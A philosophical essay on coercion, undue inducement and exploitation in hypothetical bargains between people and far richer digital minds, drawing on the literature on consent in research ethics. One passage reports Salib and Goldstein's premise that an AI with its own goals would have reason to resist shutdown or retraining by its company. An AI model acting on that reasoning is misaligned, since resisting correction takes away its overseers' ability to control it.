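# Irresistible offers, undue inducement and exploitation in bargains between humans and vastly richer digital minds

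## What would a bargain between a person and a far richer digital mind look like?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers rather than in a brain. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mind could be conscious, but it could bargain without being conscious if it had aims of its own and could hold wealth and make agreements. No digital mind meets those conditions today. Suppose one did, and was so rich that it could offer any person a life-changing sum and hardly notice the expense. The offer might be irresistible in the sense that refusing it would seem unreasonable, or in the sense that the person would be psychologically unable to refuse. Philosophers, economists and research ethicists have argued for decades about very generous offers between humans. Conclusions about digital minds have to stay conditional because they rest mostly on those arguments and some experiments on human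 subjects.

### How a digital mind could become so rich

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how digital minds could be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run them. Their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries, and each new copy would arrive fully trained. Processors already run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. Digital minds could also live on fewer resources, since they would not age or need food or housing. In one hypothetical case from the paper, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy.

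Shulman and Bostrom list these features mainly to show how much well-being such minds could get from a given stock of resources. The features don't necessarily make the minds rich, and easy copying may even make each copy poor. They also point out that if anyone can add another worker for the price of the hardware, competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running the machine. So a very rich digital mind is more likely to be an owner than a worker, or perhaps a large group of copies that pool what they earn.

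*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) supports that guess with a model of an economy in which computers can do every kind of work. As computing power grows, almost all income ends up with its owners. Restrepo cites estimates that put a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, all the world's computers at about 10^21, and the long-run potential as high as 10^54. At the upper figure, eight billion brains come to roughly 10^28, a negligible fraction of that potential.

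What would be left for people? Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", their word for minds that get far more well-being out of resources than humans can:

- humans get 100%;
- super-beneficiaries get 100%;
- super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

They favour the last as a compromise. Someone who only wants the greatest total well-being should find it about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they think it could be over 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because they expect digital minds to increase the total available to share by many orders of magnitude. If that total grew a millionfold, for example, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything there is to share now.

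That figure is for humanity as a whole, and people could still divide their share very unequally. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a later and avowedly tentative list of proposals, suggests some minimums: a fantastically good life for everybody, then a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person, then perhaps 10% of all wealth for existing humanity. Bostrom and Shulman find the case for each weaker than for the one before. A person with even the first guarantee would already be comfortable when entering any bargain, while someone without it might have very little.

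### What people would have left to sell

A machine that can't legally own anything can't buy anything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for changing this to protect humans. Under present law, an AI company owns its systems and may switch off or retrain one whose goals it dislikes. A capable system with its own goals would therefore have reason to resist. The company and the government would then have reason to move first, which would give the system reason to do the same. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to attacking each other. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

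Suppose the two sides can now trade indefinitely, and each small deal is worth 3 to each party. After 1,667 deals, each has earned more than 5,000, so even a successful surprise attack would have been worse. For this to work, AIs need contracts that courts will enforce, property they can keep, and the right to sue over injuries. If an AI couldn't sue, humans could destroy it for refusing an offer, so their offers would look a lot like threats. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have all three rights.

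The payoffs are schematic, as Salib and Goldstein say, and a side that expects the other to attack still does best by attacking. Their argument also depends on people continuing to have something that AIs want.

Land and other natural resources are the simplest things a person could sell to a digital mind. If the digital mind values a plot more than its owner does, both can gain from a sale. The price might be high. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that a large enough population of machines with artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to replace human workers at every task, could bid up the price of land to run more hardware. But an owner can sell a plot only once, and Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources keeps the peace only until the resources have changed hands.

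So they put more weight on labour, and appeal to comparative advantage, the idea that who should do a task depends on what each party gives up by doing it. Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, losing $500 in billing. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Although Alice is faster, she saves $200 by hiring Betty. In the same way, a digital mind whose own work was immensely valuable might pay a human to look after its server racks.

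Alice hires Betty because Alice's own hours are limited. A digital mind can copy itself, so it would need some other shortage as a reason to hire people. Salib and Goldstein think people keep their advantage if chips are scarce, because people don't run on chips. But people lose that advantage if energy is scarce, because they need energy to live, and a machine that can do the same job with less would rather keep the energy for itself.

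Restrepo is doubtful for a different reason. In his model, computers can reproduce any human's work with a finite amount of computing power, so nobody can earn more than the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. Wages stay above zero and on average end up higher than before AGI, but they stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Machines eventually do every essential kind of work, sometimes alongside people, because an economy can't keep growing if only a fixed number of humans supply something essential to it. This differs from a simple reading of comparative advantage, in which people might keep some essential jobs to themselves.

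Barnett expects a worse outcome for wages than Restrepo's model implies. Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trading, but the wage can still be too low to buy food. Barnett adds land, which Restrepo's model leaves out, and other inputs that investment can't expand. Once innovation slows, these drag wages down as the number of machines grows. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that there was a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People might still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

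Long-run economic models suggest that ordinary labour could give a person little to bargain with, and that a rich digital mind might be more interested in what only a human can supply. It is hard to know how much to trust these models, since they describe an economy nobody has seen.

Political influence is one such thing. Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether AIs should have political rights, and they note that foreign companies and non-citizens in the United States already own property and sign contracts without full political rights. A wealthy mind without a vote would depend on human voters for its tax bill and the safety of its property, so it would have a reason to pay for their support. Most democracies ban the outright sale of votes, but there are many legal ways to pay for political help.

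A person could also sell consent to a change in their own mind. Bostrom and Shulman expect future neurological technology to allow fairly fine control over what a human wants. Some people would welcome that, for instance to break an addiction. A digital mind might want to buy loyalty, or just neighbours whose wishes clash less with its own. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a person who misjudges the change may not want to reverse it, because their motives will have changed. They suggest stricter standards of informed consent, among other safeguards.

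### What AI agents pay people now

AI systems already trade with people on a modest scale. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) post jobs, choose workers and pay them. Its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles. According to JURIST's July 2026 legal commentary, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, the agent usually works for a company or a developer and has no legal identity of its own. The jobs are small, such as checking that a shop address exists or finding and watering a thirsty tree.

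The sums are also small. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from February and found a median price of $25 per worker, with a range of $1 to $1,000 after excluding two joke listings. Many of the employers may be people. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), coders reviewed 779 task listings from the end of May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as having a human requester and 72 as having an agent or bot, but the labels were unverified. Even an agent that does hire someone this way is spending a small amount of its owner's money, which is very different from a digital mind spending millions of its own.

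### Ana's offer

Ana owns $100,000 in all, including a small plot of land. A digital mind worth $10 trillion offers her $10 million. That is a hundred times everything she has and a millionth of what the mind has; a millionth of Ana's own wealth would be ten cents. The mind could make the same offer to 10,000 people and spend 1% of its fortune. Assume that it tells the truth, can pay, and makes no threats, and that if Ana says no she is exactly where she was before. In return it may ask for one of these:

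- (a) her plot of land;
- (b) a year as a subject in a trial that is risky but reversible;
- (c) a permanent change in what she wants.

In case (a), the mind pays at least a hundred times the market price, because the plot can't be worth more than Ana's total wealth. She could buy a much better plot with the money, unless she cares about this one in particular. Case (b) puts her health at risk, because the trial's effects are meant to be reversible but something could still go wrong. Still, after that year she should want roughly what she wants now. In case (c), the deal itself changes what she wants. By the time she spends the $10 million, she will judge the deal by her new wants, so being pleased with it is poor evidence that she chose well.

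Would Ana's "yes" be enough to make the deal acceptable? In medicine and research, valid consent has three conditions. Ana must have capacity, meaning she can understand and weigh the choice. She must know what she is agreeing to, including the risks. And she must choose voluntarily, free of controlling pressure.

People may object to Ana's deal for quite different reasons. One is coercion, meaning that the offer forces her to accept, so her agreement isn't voluntary. Another is undue inducement, meaning that the money leads her to judge badly and so accept a serious risk against her own interests or values. The third is exploitation, meaning that the mind takes unfair advantage of her, which can happen even if she consents and ends up far richer. For example, Ana might sell her plot freely and with a clear head for $10 million, when it is worth billions to the mind and only the mind's bargaining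 power keeps the price that low.

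## Can an offer be coercive if it only adds an option?

Ana can turn down the digital mind's offer and be no worse off, so the offer only adds an option. Many people still think that money can coerce. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019) cites a 2012 survey of researchers, members of research ethics committees and others involved in studies on human subjects. Of those who answered, 65% agreed that a payment is coercion if it gets people to join a study they would otherwise have refused, and 82% agreed when people feel they have no reasonable alternative. Substantial payments made 42% very concerned, compared with 4% for token payments. Most philosophers who have written about this think payments aren't coercive, because coercion requires a threat and a payment is an offer.

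### How to tell a threat from an offer

Modern work on the question goes back largely to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion*. On Nozick's analysis, which Pugh (2018) sets out in *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer*, a robber who says "your money or your life" coerces the victim by announcing a consequence that makes refusing worse than paying. The victim must also believe the robber and pay partly to avoid being shot. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes a robbery without coercion, in which the victim thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity.

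Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal's consequences with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A threat makes the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer makes them better off. He thought a rational person would be willing to receive even a poor offer, since they can refuse it, but that nobody would choose to be threatened by a robber.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner turned the test into a comparison of three quantities, which Stevens (1988) discusses in *Coercive Offers*:

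- *a*: how good it would be for the recipient to accept;
- *b*: how good it would be to refuse;
- *n*: how good things would have been without the proposal.

An offer makes complying better than the normal course of events and leaves refusing no better or worse than it (a > b = n). A threat makes both worse than the normal course, and refusing the worst (n > a > b). A robber's victim would rather keep both money and life, but would rather lose the money than die. Steiner also allows for a mixture, a "throffer", in which complying is better than the normal course and refusing is worse (a > n > b). An employer who promises a bonus for working on Sunday and dismissal for refusing makes a throffer.

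Ana loses nothing by refusing, so b equals n. If the mind raises its price from $10 million to $10 billion, only a increases, so the proposal is still an offer. Stevens thinks Steiner's test is wrong because an offer can be so poor that refusing beats accepting (b > a). That objection doesn't affect Ana's case, where the difficulty is that the offer is so good.

### The drowning case

The verdict can change if n stands for what morally should have happened rather than what would in fact have happened. In a case from the course handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (Berkovski, 2026), B is drowning and A proposes to rescue B for $10,000. On the factual baseline, A makes no proposal and B drowns. B would much rather live and pay $10,000, so the proposal is an offer. But if A has a duty to rescue B, then on the moral baseline A does so, and B lives and keeps the $10,000. Relative to that baseline,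 A is threatening to withhold the rescue unless B pays.

Nozick saw that the two baselines can lead to different verdicts. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. That improves on an ordinary day, but morally the owner shouldn't be beating or owning anyone. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat. Nozick also counted it as a threat when a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 one day demands an unpleasant task as well. Morally the dealer should supply nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so that is the baseline.

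Critics thought this gave too much weight to the recipient's preferences. The "normal course of events" is also an unreliable guide. Harry Frankfurt objected that, by this standard, any shopkeeper's price rise counts as a threat.

### Wertheimer's two conditions

In later work Nozick used only the moral baseline. So did Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* deals with, among other things, when pressure makes consent invalid. Both Millum and Garnett and Gauthier, in *Just Bargains*, set out Wertheimer's conditions for that kind of coercion, which come to this:

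1. The person has no reasonable alternative to accepting.
2. If the person refuses, the proposer will leave them worse off than they have a right to be with respect to the proposer.

A robber meets both conditions. So does a lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer, because swimmers have a right to a lifeguard's help. A patient with appendicitis who must choose between an operation and death has no reasonable alternative, but the surgeon who offers the operation isn't proposing to violate any right. This is true even if the surgeon charges for it, as long as the patient has no right to free treatment.

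The words "with respect to the proposer" limit the test to what the proposer owes. If a government fails to pay its poorest citizens an income it owes them, a drug company that offers them money to join a trial is still not coercing them in Wertheimer's sense, because the company never owed them that income.

Whether an offer is coercive can depend on what the person receiving it already has a right to. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, compares two pharmacists. One runs a private business and charges a reasonable $50 for a medicine that the customer urgently needs. The other works for a public service that must supply the medicine free, and demands a $50 bribe. Both customers face the same choice between $50 and no medicine, but only the one who paid the bribe could reasonably demand the money back on grounds of coercion, because that customer already had a right to the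 medicine for free.

This approach has problems. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I'll shoot" may be acting within their rights, but Kiener notes that many people would still call it coercion. Zimmerman makes a more general objection in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981). People who argue over whether employers coerce badly paid workers think they are arguing about freedom. If coercion depends on rights, they first have to settle who has a right to what, and after that the question of coercion hardly matters. Zimmerman's objection seems right about freedom, but less damaging to a theory of consent. The private pharmacist's customer is no freer to go without the medicine than the customer who pays a bribe, but still has no claim to a refund.

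Wertheimer also accepted that people use "coerce" more loosely. Berkovski reports Wertheimer's example of a synagogue that charges non-members so much more for tuition that joining is cheaper. Parents might well say that the price coerces them into joining, since refusing would be irrational, without meaning that their membership is invalid. Someone who says that $10 million would coerce Ana may be using the word in the same way.

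### The millionaire's offer

In his 1986 book *Harm to Self*, Joel Feinberg describes a famous case of an offer that seems to coerce. A woman's child will die without expensive surgery. A millionaire who had nothing to do with the illness offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for a time. Feinberg compares him with a gunman who threatens to shoot the child unless she sleeps with him. To the woman, the millionaire's terms are just as repugnant and hard to resist as the gunman's.

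Feinberg accepts that the millionaire gives the woman an option she lacked. He still calls the offer coercive, because she can avoid something intolerable only by meeting the millionaire's demand, and the millionaire intends to force her choice in this way. A coercive offer differs from an enticement, as Pugh explains, because at least one of the outcomes must be a great evil and not merely a smaller good. There must also be a large gap between the value of what the proposer offers and the burden of what he demands. So on Feinberg's account, a bigger payment may add to the pressure on someone who is already desperate, but it can't by itself make an acceptable life intolerable.

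Even so, Feinberg thinks the woman's consent is valid, though less than fully voluntary. He holds that consent is almost always invalid when the proposer deliberately created the plight he exploits, but often valid when the plight already existed. Pugh points out that Feinberg doesn't explain why the cause of the plight should matter so much to consent when it doesn't matter to coercion.

Wertheimer denies that the millionaire coerces the mother. He has no obligation to spend his fortune on her child, so he violates no right by keeping it. Her terrible alternatives don't make the offer coercive either. A patient with gangrene may have to choose between losing a leg and dying, but nobody thinks this makes the patient's consent to surgery invalid.

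Gauthier objects that the best outcome is unavailable for different reasons in the two cases. Medicine can't save the patient's leg, but the child could have the operation and the mother could keep her independence if surgery cost less or the state paid for it. That is a good reason to blame the society that sets those terms, but it doesn't show that the millionaire coerces her unless he helped to set them. A very rich digital mind might have helped, for instance by funding a campaign against public health care.

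Wertheimer does count it as coercion when an employer offers a job only in return for sex, because of what a ban would achieve. Employers need workers, so if the law forbids such proposals, they will make ordinary job offers instead. By contrast, he expects a ban on the millionaire's proposal would just leave mothers without the money. By the same reasoning, what Ana has a right to expect from a digital mind would depend partly on how it would respond to a ban. A mind that badly needed people for its trial might offer fairer terms, while one acting on a whim might make no offer at all.

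### Preventing a better alternative

Zimmerman agrees with Feinberg that offers can coerce, but thinks whether they do depends crucially on how the recipient became so vulnerable. He imagines an island with two factories, where every job is much worse than the jobs on the mainland. One factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on the island's beach, and returns the next day to offer him work so he won't starve. In another version, the other owner finds the man first and makes the same offer. Both owners may be exploiting him, but Zimmerman says only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper took away his freedom to look for work on the mainland.

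Zimmerman keeps to the factual baseline, so he counts both proposals as real offers. On his account, an offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer to have been in some other feasible situation before the offer, and the proposer actively prevented that. For example, a rescuer who charges a drowning person their life savings is coercing them if the rescuer threw them into the water or secretly removed the life jacket from their boat before it capsized. A passing stranger who charges the same price exploits the drowning person without coercing them, and Zimmerman's account treats Feinberg's millionaire the same way. Feinberg thought it dogmatic of Zimmerman to assume that coercion must leave people less free on balance.

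It is hard to say what counts as preventing something. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* (Tretyakov, 2018) discusses Lawrence Alexander's 1983 reply to Zimmerman. Even the innocent factory owner prevents the castaway from taking the money in his safe and going home. Zimmerman could say that an owner prevents only what the castaway would have had if the owner had never existed. The money in the safe would then not count, since it wouldn't be there without the owner. But the land would still be there, so anyone who owns land would be preventing somebody else from having it. If the castaway owned all the land instead, his job offers to the factory owner would be coercive too.

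Monopolies raise a similar problem. Zimmerman was inclined to say that someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then sells it to infected people at an outrageous price coerces them. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's supply, he would call the same price mere exploitation. In his answer to Alexander, he conceded that a monopolist's refusing to give people a resource is nearly the same as preventing them from having it. He suggested that a monopolist coerces if he set out to acquire the whole supply, but only exploits if he got it by luck or as a gift.

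Digital minds might come to own much of the world's land and energy. A mind that bought every farm near Ana to make her depend on it would resemble the penicillin buyer. Barnett's scenario, in which a huge population of machines bids up the price of land, is harder to judge, because it could happen without any mind intending to make anyone poor. Zimmerman suspects that intention matters. He compares two prosecutors. The first brings a serious charge because the evidence supports it, and only later thinks of a plea bargain. The second has a weak case and brings the charge to scare the defendant into a plea bargain. Only the second seems to him to coerce the defendant.

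### Coercion that leaves consent valid

Millum and Garnett think the two sides are partly talking about different things. They accept Wertheimer's account of the coercion that undermines consent, and add a second kind, "coercion as subjection", a harm people suffer when someone forces them to serve purposes they don't share.

Their main example is a trial of a blood pressure drug in a poor African country. The researchers pay $100, most people in the area live on less than a dollar a day, and the risks aren't excessive. The payment coerces a participant, in this sense, if three things are true:

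- she joins because it is her only way to avoid something she finds unacceptably bad, such as continued dire poverty;
- the researchers got her to join by helping to make it her only way out;
- the researchers have aims in getting her to join that don't also move her.

The researchers didn't make her poor, but they did help to make the trial her only way out, because she had no way out before they came and now has one on their terms. They want data, so they don't share her aim of getting cash. If they wanted only to relieve her poverty, they would share that aim and the money would simply be a gift.

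Since coercion as subjection harms a participant's well-being, her consent can still be valid, and the trial may still be good for her overall. Millum and Garnett give the example of a study that provides HIV treatment to people who can't get it elsewhere, and uses their records and samples to study immune disorders. Patients who don't care about the research are coerced in this sense, yet the study is plainly permissible and probably praiseworthy.

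On their account, whether an offer is coercive depends on how bad it would be to refuse, not on how good it would be to accept. A flu study that pays healthy volunteers $5,000 for up to ten days in a medical centre wouldn't coerce most American college students, since they could turn it down and still have an acceptable life. A dollar a day could coerce someone desperate, and a larger payment would be no more coercive but would do more to make up for the harm. Garnett reaches the same conclusion about a very poor man who sells a kidney for $1,000. A million dollars would have coerced him just as much, though it would be much harder to call the deal exploitative.

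Competition can help too. If two employers each make a poor worker an acceptable offer, the worker can refuse either one, and Garnett accepts that neither employer then subjects the worker to its will. A second rich digital mind might protect Ana in the same way if it were independent of the first. She would still be dealing with a single will if the two minds were copies that pooled their money and followed one plan.

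An awkward consequence of the account is that a starving person whom everyone ignores suffers no subjection, but starts to suffer it when someone offers a way out. Millum and Garnett can rightly reply that the person is still better off overall, but that leaves unclear how much the harm of subjection should count, and they admit that they rely on intuition to judge its size.

### Three versions of Ana

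Suppose that in one version of the story Ana has a secure home and income. In another she is destitute. Illness has used up her savings, nobody else will help her or buy her plot, and the digital mind had no part in any of it. In a third, the mind caused her poverty or owes her a share of its wealth.

| Account | Ana is comfortable | Ana is destitute through no act of the mind | The mind ruined Ana or owes her a share |
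|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's test with the factual baseline | Not coercive | Not coercive | Not coercive |
| Wertheimer | Not coercive | Coercive only if the mind has a duty to help her | Coercive if she can't reasonably refuse and refusing costs her what the mind owes |
| Feinberg | An enticement | Coercive if she dreads what the mind asks; consent usually valid | As for destitute Ana, but consent almost always invalid if the mind ruined her on purpose |
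| Zimmerman | Not coercive | Not coercive | Coercive if the mind keeps her from something better |
| Millum and Garnett | Not coercive | Coercive as subjection; consent valid unless the mind has a duty to help her | Coercive as subjection if she is destitute; consent invalid if Wertheimer's conditions hold |

The accounts all agree that the offer doesn't coerce comfortable Ana, and they would still agree if the mind offered her $10 billion. She can say no and go on living well, and the mind hasn't taken anything from her or threatened to.

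Whether an offer to destitute Ana is coercive depends largely on whether the mind already has a duty to help her. Food and shelter for a year might cost $10,000, a billionth of the mind's $10 trillion. If a passer-by must save a drowning stranger when doing so is easy and safe, it is hard to see why the mind may let Ana starve. Her moral baseline would then include food and shelter, but not $10 million. "Join my trial for $10 million, or starve" would meet both of Wertheimer's conditions. If the mind first gave her food and shelter and then offered the $10 million, the offer would meet neither.

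Someone could reply that many people may be as badly off as Ana. Garnett makes a similar point about employers, whose duty may be to help whoever needs it most. If the mind divided its whole fortune equally among eight billion people, each would get $1,250. So even if the mind owes Ana a meal, it can't owe everyone nearly as much as it offers her.

Whether an offer is coercive also depends on what the mind asks for. Feinberg's coercive offers involve doing something unappealing, and selling a small plot for at least a hundred times its price hardly qualifies unless Ana loves the place. The risky trial fits his description better. On Millum and Garnett's account, the trial would subject her less if she also wanted the research to succeed. The permanent change in her wants is more troubling, because afterwards she might share the mind's aims and happily agree to whatever it proposed next. Garnett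 wouldn't treat that agreement as a sign of freedom if the mind had produced her motives by manipulation or indoctrination. It's less clear what he should say about a change she knowingly sold.

If the mind had ruined Ana by fraud, it would owe her compensation, and it couldn't rightly make her join a trial to get it. Zimmerman calls a parallel case coercive, in which a debtor will repay an old loan only if the lender does some disagreeable job. The accounts disagree most when the mind made Ana poor without breaking any rule. Suppose it bought the land she rented, at a fair price and with no ill intent. Wertheimer would find no coercion unless the mind had some separate duty to help her. Zimmerman might still find it, since without the mind she would have had a decent living.

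Suppose destitute Ana has a right to $1 million of the mind's wealth, whether or not she joins the trial. The mind says it will pay her $10 million if she joins and nothing if she refuses. Measured from the moral baseline, n is $1 million, b is zero, and a is $10 million minus the trial's burdens on her. As long as a is above n, this is a throffer, because the mind offers her an extra $9 million but also threatens to withhold the $1 million she is already owed. The threat remains even if the mind raises the payment from $10 million to $10 billion. If the mind instead pays her the $1 million first and then offers $9 million for joining, she can still end up with $10 million, without being threatened. On Nozick's analysis, the threat coerces her only if avoiding the threatened loss is part of her reason for agreeing. If she joins purely for the extra $9 million, the mind has wronged her but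 hasn't coerced her.

A proposal can be coercive in Wertheimer's sense even when little is at stake, if it sets a condition on something the recipient is already owed. Garnett describes a customs official who will seize a rich traveller's necktie unless the traveller pays a $100 bribe. A new tie would cost $110, so the traveller pays. He can rightly demand the money back, but he was never at the official's mercy. Ana would be in much the same position if she were comfortable and the mind held back something it owed her.

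So whether such an offer is coercive depends on what rich digital minds owe people before any bargain starts. The minimum shares that Bostrom and Shulman suggest for humanity don't settle this, because they don't by themselves make any particular mind owe Ana anything. A government could collect her share in taxes and pay it to her before the mind approached her, so the mind couldn't attach conditions to it.

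## Is acceptance voluntary when the offer is too good to refuse?

Suppose Ana already has whatever the digital mind owes her, so its offer of $10 million involves no threat. Her acceptance might still not be voluntary, because perhaps a large enough sum can control someone on its own.

### Unreasonable to refuse, or impossible to refuse

An offer can be irresistible because the reasons for accepting are overwhelming, or because the person couldn't refuse even if they judged that they should. A scientist offered her ideal job at triple her salary may have no good reason to decline, but she would decline if she learned that the laboratory fakes its results. A gambler who has sworn to stop may take a free $50 bet even though he judges that he should refuse it.

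Having a strong reason to accept an offer seems compatible with accepting it freely. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, describes a man in New York who is content with his job when a firm in Houston offers him $2,000 a year more. He hesitates because of his friends and his pension, but can't resist once the firm adds another $1,000. Feinberg thinks that if any offer is noncoercive, this one is, because the man is choosing the better of two good things. He thinks the same holds when one option is vastly better, as for a college athlete choosing between finishing a degree and a contract worth several million dollars. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, adds that refusing £1 million for giving a lecture might be irrational, but that people can clearly consent to being paid for their services.

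If strong reasons took away freedom, people would be freest when they had hardly any reason to prefer one option to another, which is hard to believe. Alan Fuchs, whom Feinberg quotes, makes the point by adding three more millionaires to the case of the one who wants the sick child's mother as his mistress. The second asks her only to undress, the third wants a kiss, and the fourth will pay if she pours him a brandy. Each offer is a better bargain for her than the last, so refusing makes less sense, yet her acceptance looks more voluntary, and with the brandy it is almost completely so. Fuchs suggests calling the force of such strong reasons "rational pressure" to distinguish it from coercion.

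The gambler's case is more worrying because his judgement no longer affects what he does. Better information wouldn't help him, since he already knows he should refuse.

It can be hard for an observer to tell which kind of irresistible offer someone has received. If everyone accepts $10 million, that may only mean that everyone thinks accepting is wise. Asking whether the person would refuse if they had a good enough reason would reveal more. If Ana would refuse on learning that the trial would probably kill her, she hasn't lost control altogether, but she might still be unable to act on a weaker reason, such as a one in fifty chance of lasting injury.

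### Desires a person doesn't want to act on

In his 1973 essay *Coercion and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt argued that an offer can coerce someone through their own desires. Berkovski's handout on Frankfurt explains that someone who hands over a wallet under threat because it is the sensible thing to do acts under duress, but isn't coerced in Frankfurt's strict sense. They have still made a choice and are responsible for it. Strict coercion requires that the person can't stop a desire from determining what they do, and wishes that it didn't move them.

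In one of his examples, a person with a pathological terror of bees is threatened with a sting and may give in despite judging that the sting would be the lesser evil. In another, a man prefers fame to obscurity but doesn't want to be guided by that preference. When somebody offers to make him famous, he tries to overcome the desire and fails. Greenspan similarly describes an addicted smoker who smokes because she wants to but, on reflection, doesn't want to be a smoker.

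On this view, Ana is coerced if she has decided that money shouldn't determine her choice but finds that it does. She isn't coerced if she wholeheartedly wants the money, even if she couldn't have turned it down.

Frankfurt's view need not release people from agreements just because they are ashamed of their motive for accepting. Suppose a teacher wishes she cared less about money. A school offers to double her salary, and she accepts and thinks a little less of herself. Nobody would call her contract void. Frankfurt can agree, because being ashamed of a motive is different from being unable to resist it. The teacher could resist hers, since she would have said no if the new school had been a thousand miles from her children.

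The robber's calm victim is a harder case for Frankfurt. The victim does the sensible thing and so isn't coerced in Frankfurt's strict sense, but the robber has no valid consent to take the wallet. The best reply is that Frankfurt was asking when people are responsible for what they do, and a threat can invalidate consent for other reasons, such as those Wertheimer gives. So Ana's consent may be invalid even if it passes Frankfurt's test, though failing the test is a good reason to doubt it.

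### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Ignorance, fatigue, strong emotion and pressure can all reduce it, and perhaps no real choice is perfectly voluntary. But consent is either valid or not, so there must be a threshold at which a choice is voluntary enough. Feinberg thinks this threshold should be higher for riskier choices, and higher still when the possible harm can't be undone.

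If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, a friend might mention it but shouldn't grab the knife. If he is about to put arsenic on his eggs, the friend should stop him and find out whether he knows what it is. Feinberg sets a higher standard of voluntariness for the dangerous choice to make sure that the man has really chosen the risk. If he set it because he thought the man's goal wasn't worth the risk, he would be replacing the man's judgement with his own.

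Feinberg's account of voluntariness can seem to support whichever answer one likes, as one of his own cases shows. A prisoner has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence. The authorities will cut the sentence to ten years if he spends twelve months as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment, and he agrees. By the standards of ordinary life, his choice isn't voluntary. Feinberg thinks the prospect of staying in prison presses on him almost as hard as a gunman's threat would. But if we take prison as given, and nobody has drugged, beaten or misled him, he has chosen voluntarily.

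Feinberg replies that the right background depends on the purpose of the judgement. Berkovski's *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026) applies this to the mother who accepts the millionaire's offer. Her consent is voluntary enough to defend him against a charge of rape, but he couldn't sue her for backing out. Similarly, Ana's consent might be good enough to let the trial begin, but not for a court to make her finish it.

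### Having no acceptable alternative

*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) develops a simpler test proposed by Serena Olsaretti, on which a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. In Olsaretti's example, Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, but she stays because she would die on the way, so her choice to stay is non-voluntary. Wendy is not free to leave her city, which has a fence she can't get through, but she stays voluntarily because she likes living there and wouldn't leave anyway.

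Olsaretti judges alternatives by an objective standard of well-being, so a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still chooses it voluntarily. Colburn adds that each option has to be judged on its own merits, so an option doesn't become unacceptable just because refusing a much better one would be irrational. So comfortable Ana accepts voluntarily whether the mind offers her $10 million or $10 billion. If destitute Ana joins the trial for $1,000 because she will otherwise starve, her choice is non-voluntary, even though few people would call $1,000 irresistible.

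Whether Ana accepts voluntarily also depends on what she believes. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber because she doesn't know his gun is empty. Hilda acts non-voluntarily, although she could safely have refused. Ana would be in the same position if she wrongly thought she would lose her home by refusing the mind's offer.

On Colburn's account, a large payment could make a destitute person's acceptance more voluntary than a small one would. Colburn holds that a choice is non-voluntary only if the lack of acceptable alternatives is the person's sole reason for it. Destitute Ana would sell her plot for $10 million to avoid starving, but she would probably have sold it at that price even if she had been comfortable. If the attraction of the price also moves her, and would have been enough without the threat of starvation, the sale is voluntary.

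Wertheimer's patient with gangrene is a counterexample to the view that consent must be voluntary to be valid. On Olsaretti's account, the patient agrees to the amputation non-voluntarily, yet the surgeon plainly has valid consent. Pugh gives a related warning about the mother and the millionaire. Someone who blocked their deal because her consent wasn't voluntary could hardly claim to have protected her autonomy while her child died.

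Olsaretti has a good answer. In her 2008 reply to Colburn, she says she is interested in when people should have to bear the costs of their choices, which is a different question from whether their "yes" permits what is done to them. The patient's "yes" can permit the operation without making it fair to leave the patient with the bill. Similarly, destitute Ana's "yes" might permit the trial, but if the trial injured her, the mind couldn't fairly refuse to pay for her care on the grounds that she had chosen the risk.

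A critic in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* objects that acceptability comes in degrees, while Olsaretti's account needs a yes-or-no answer. The objection is fair for someone with a safe home and a job she hates. It matters less for Ana, who is either comfortable or destitute. Any account of valid consent also has to set a threshold somewhere.

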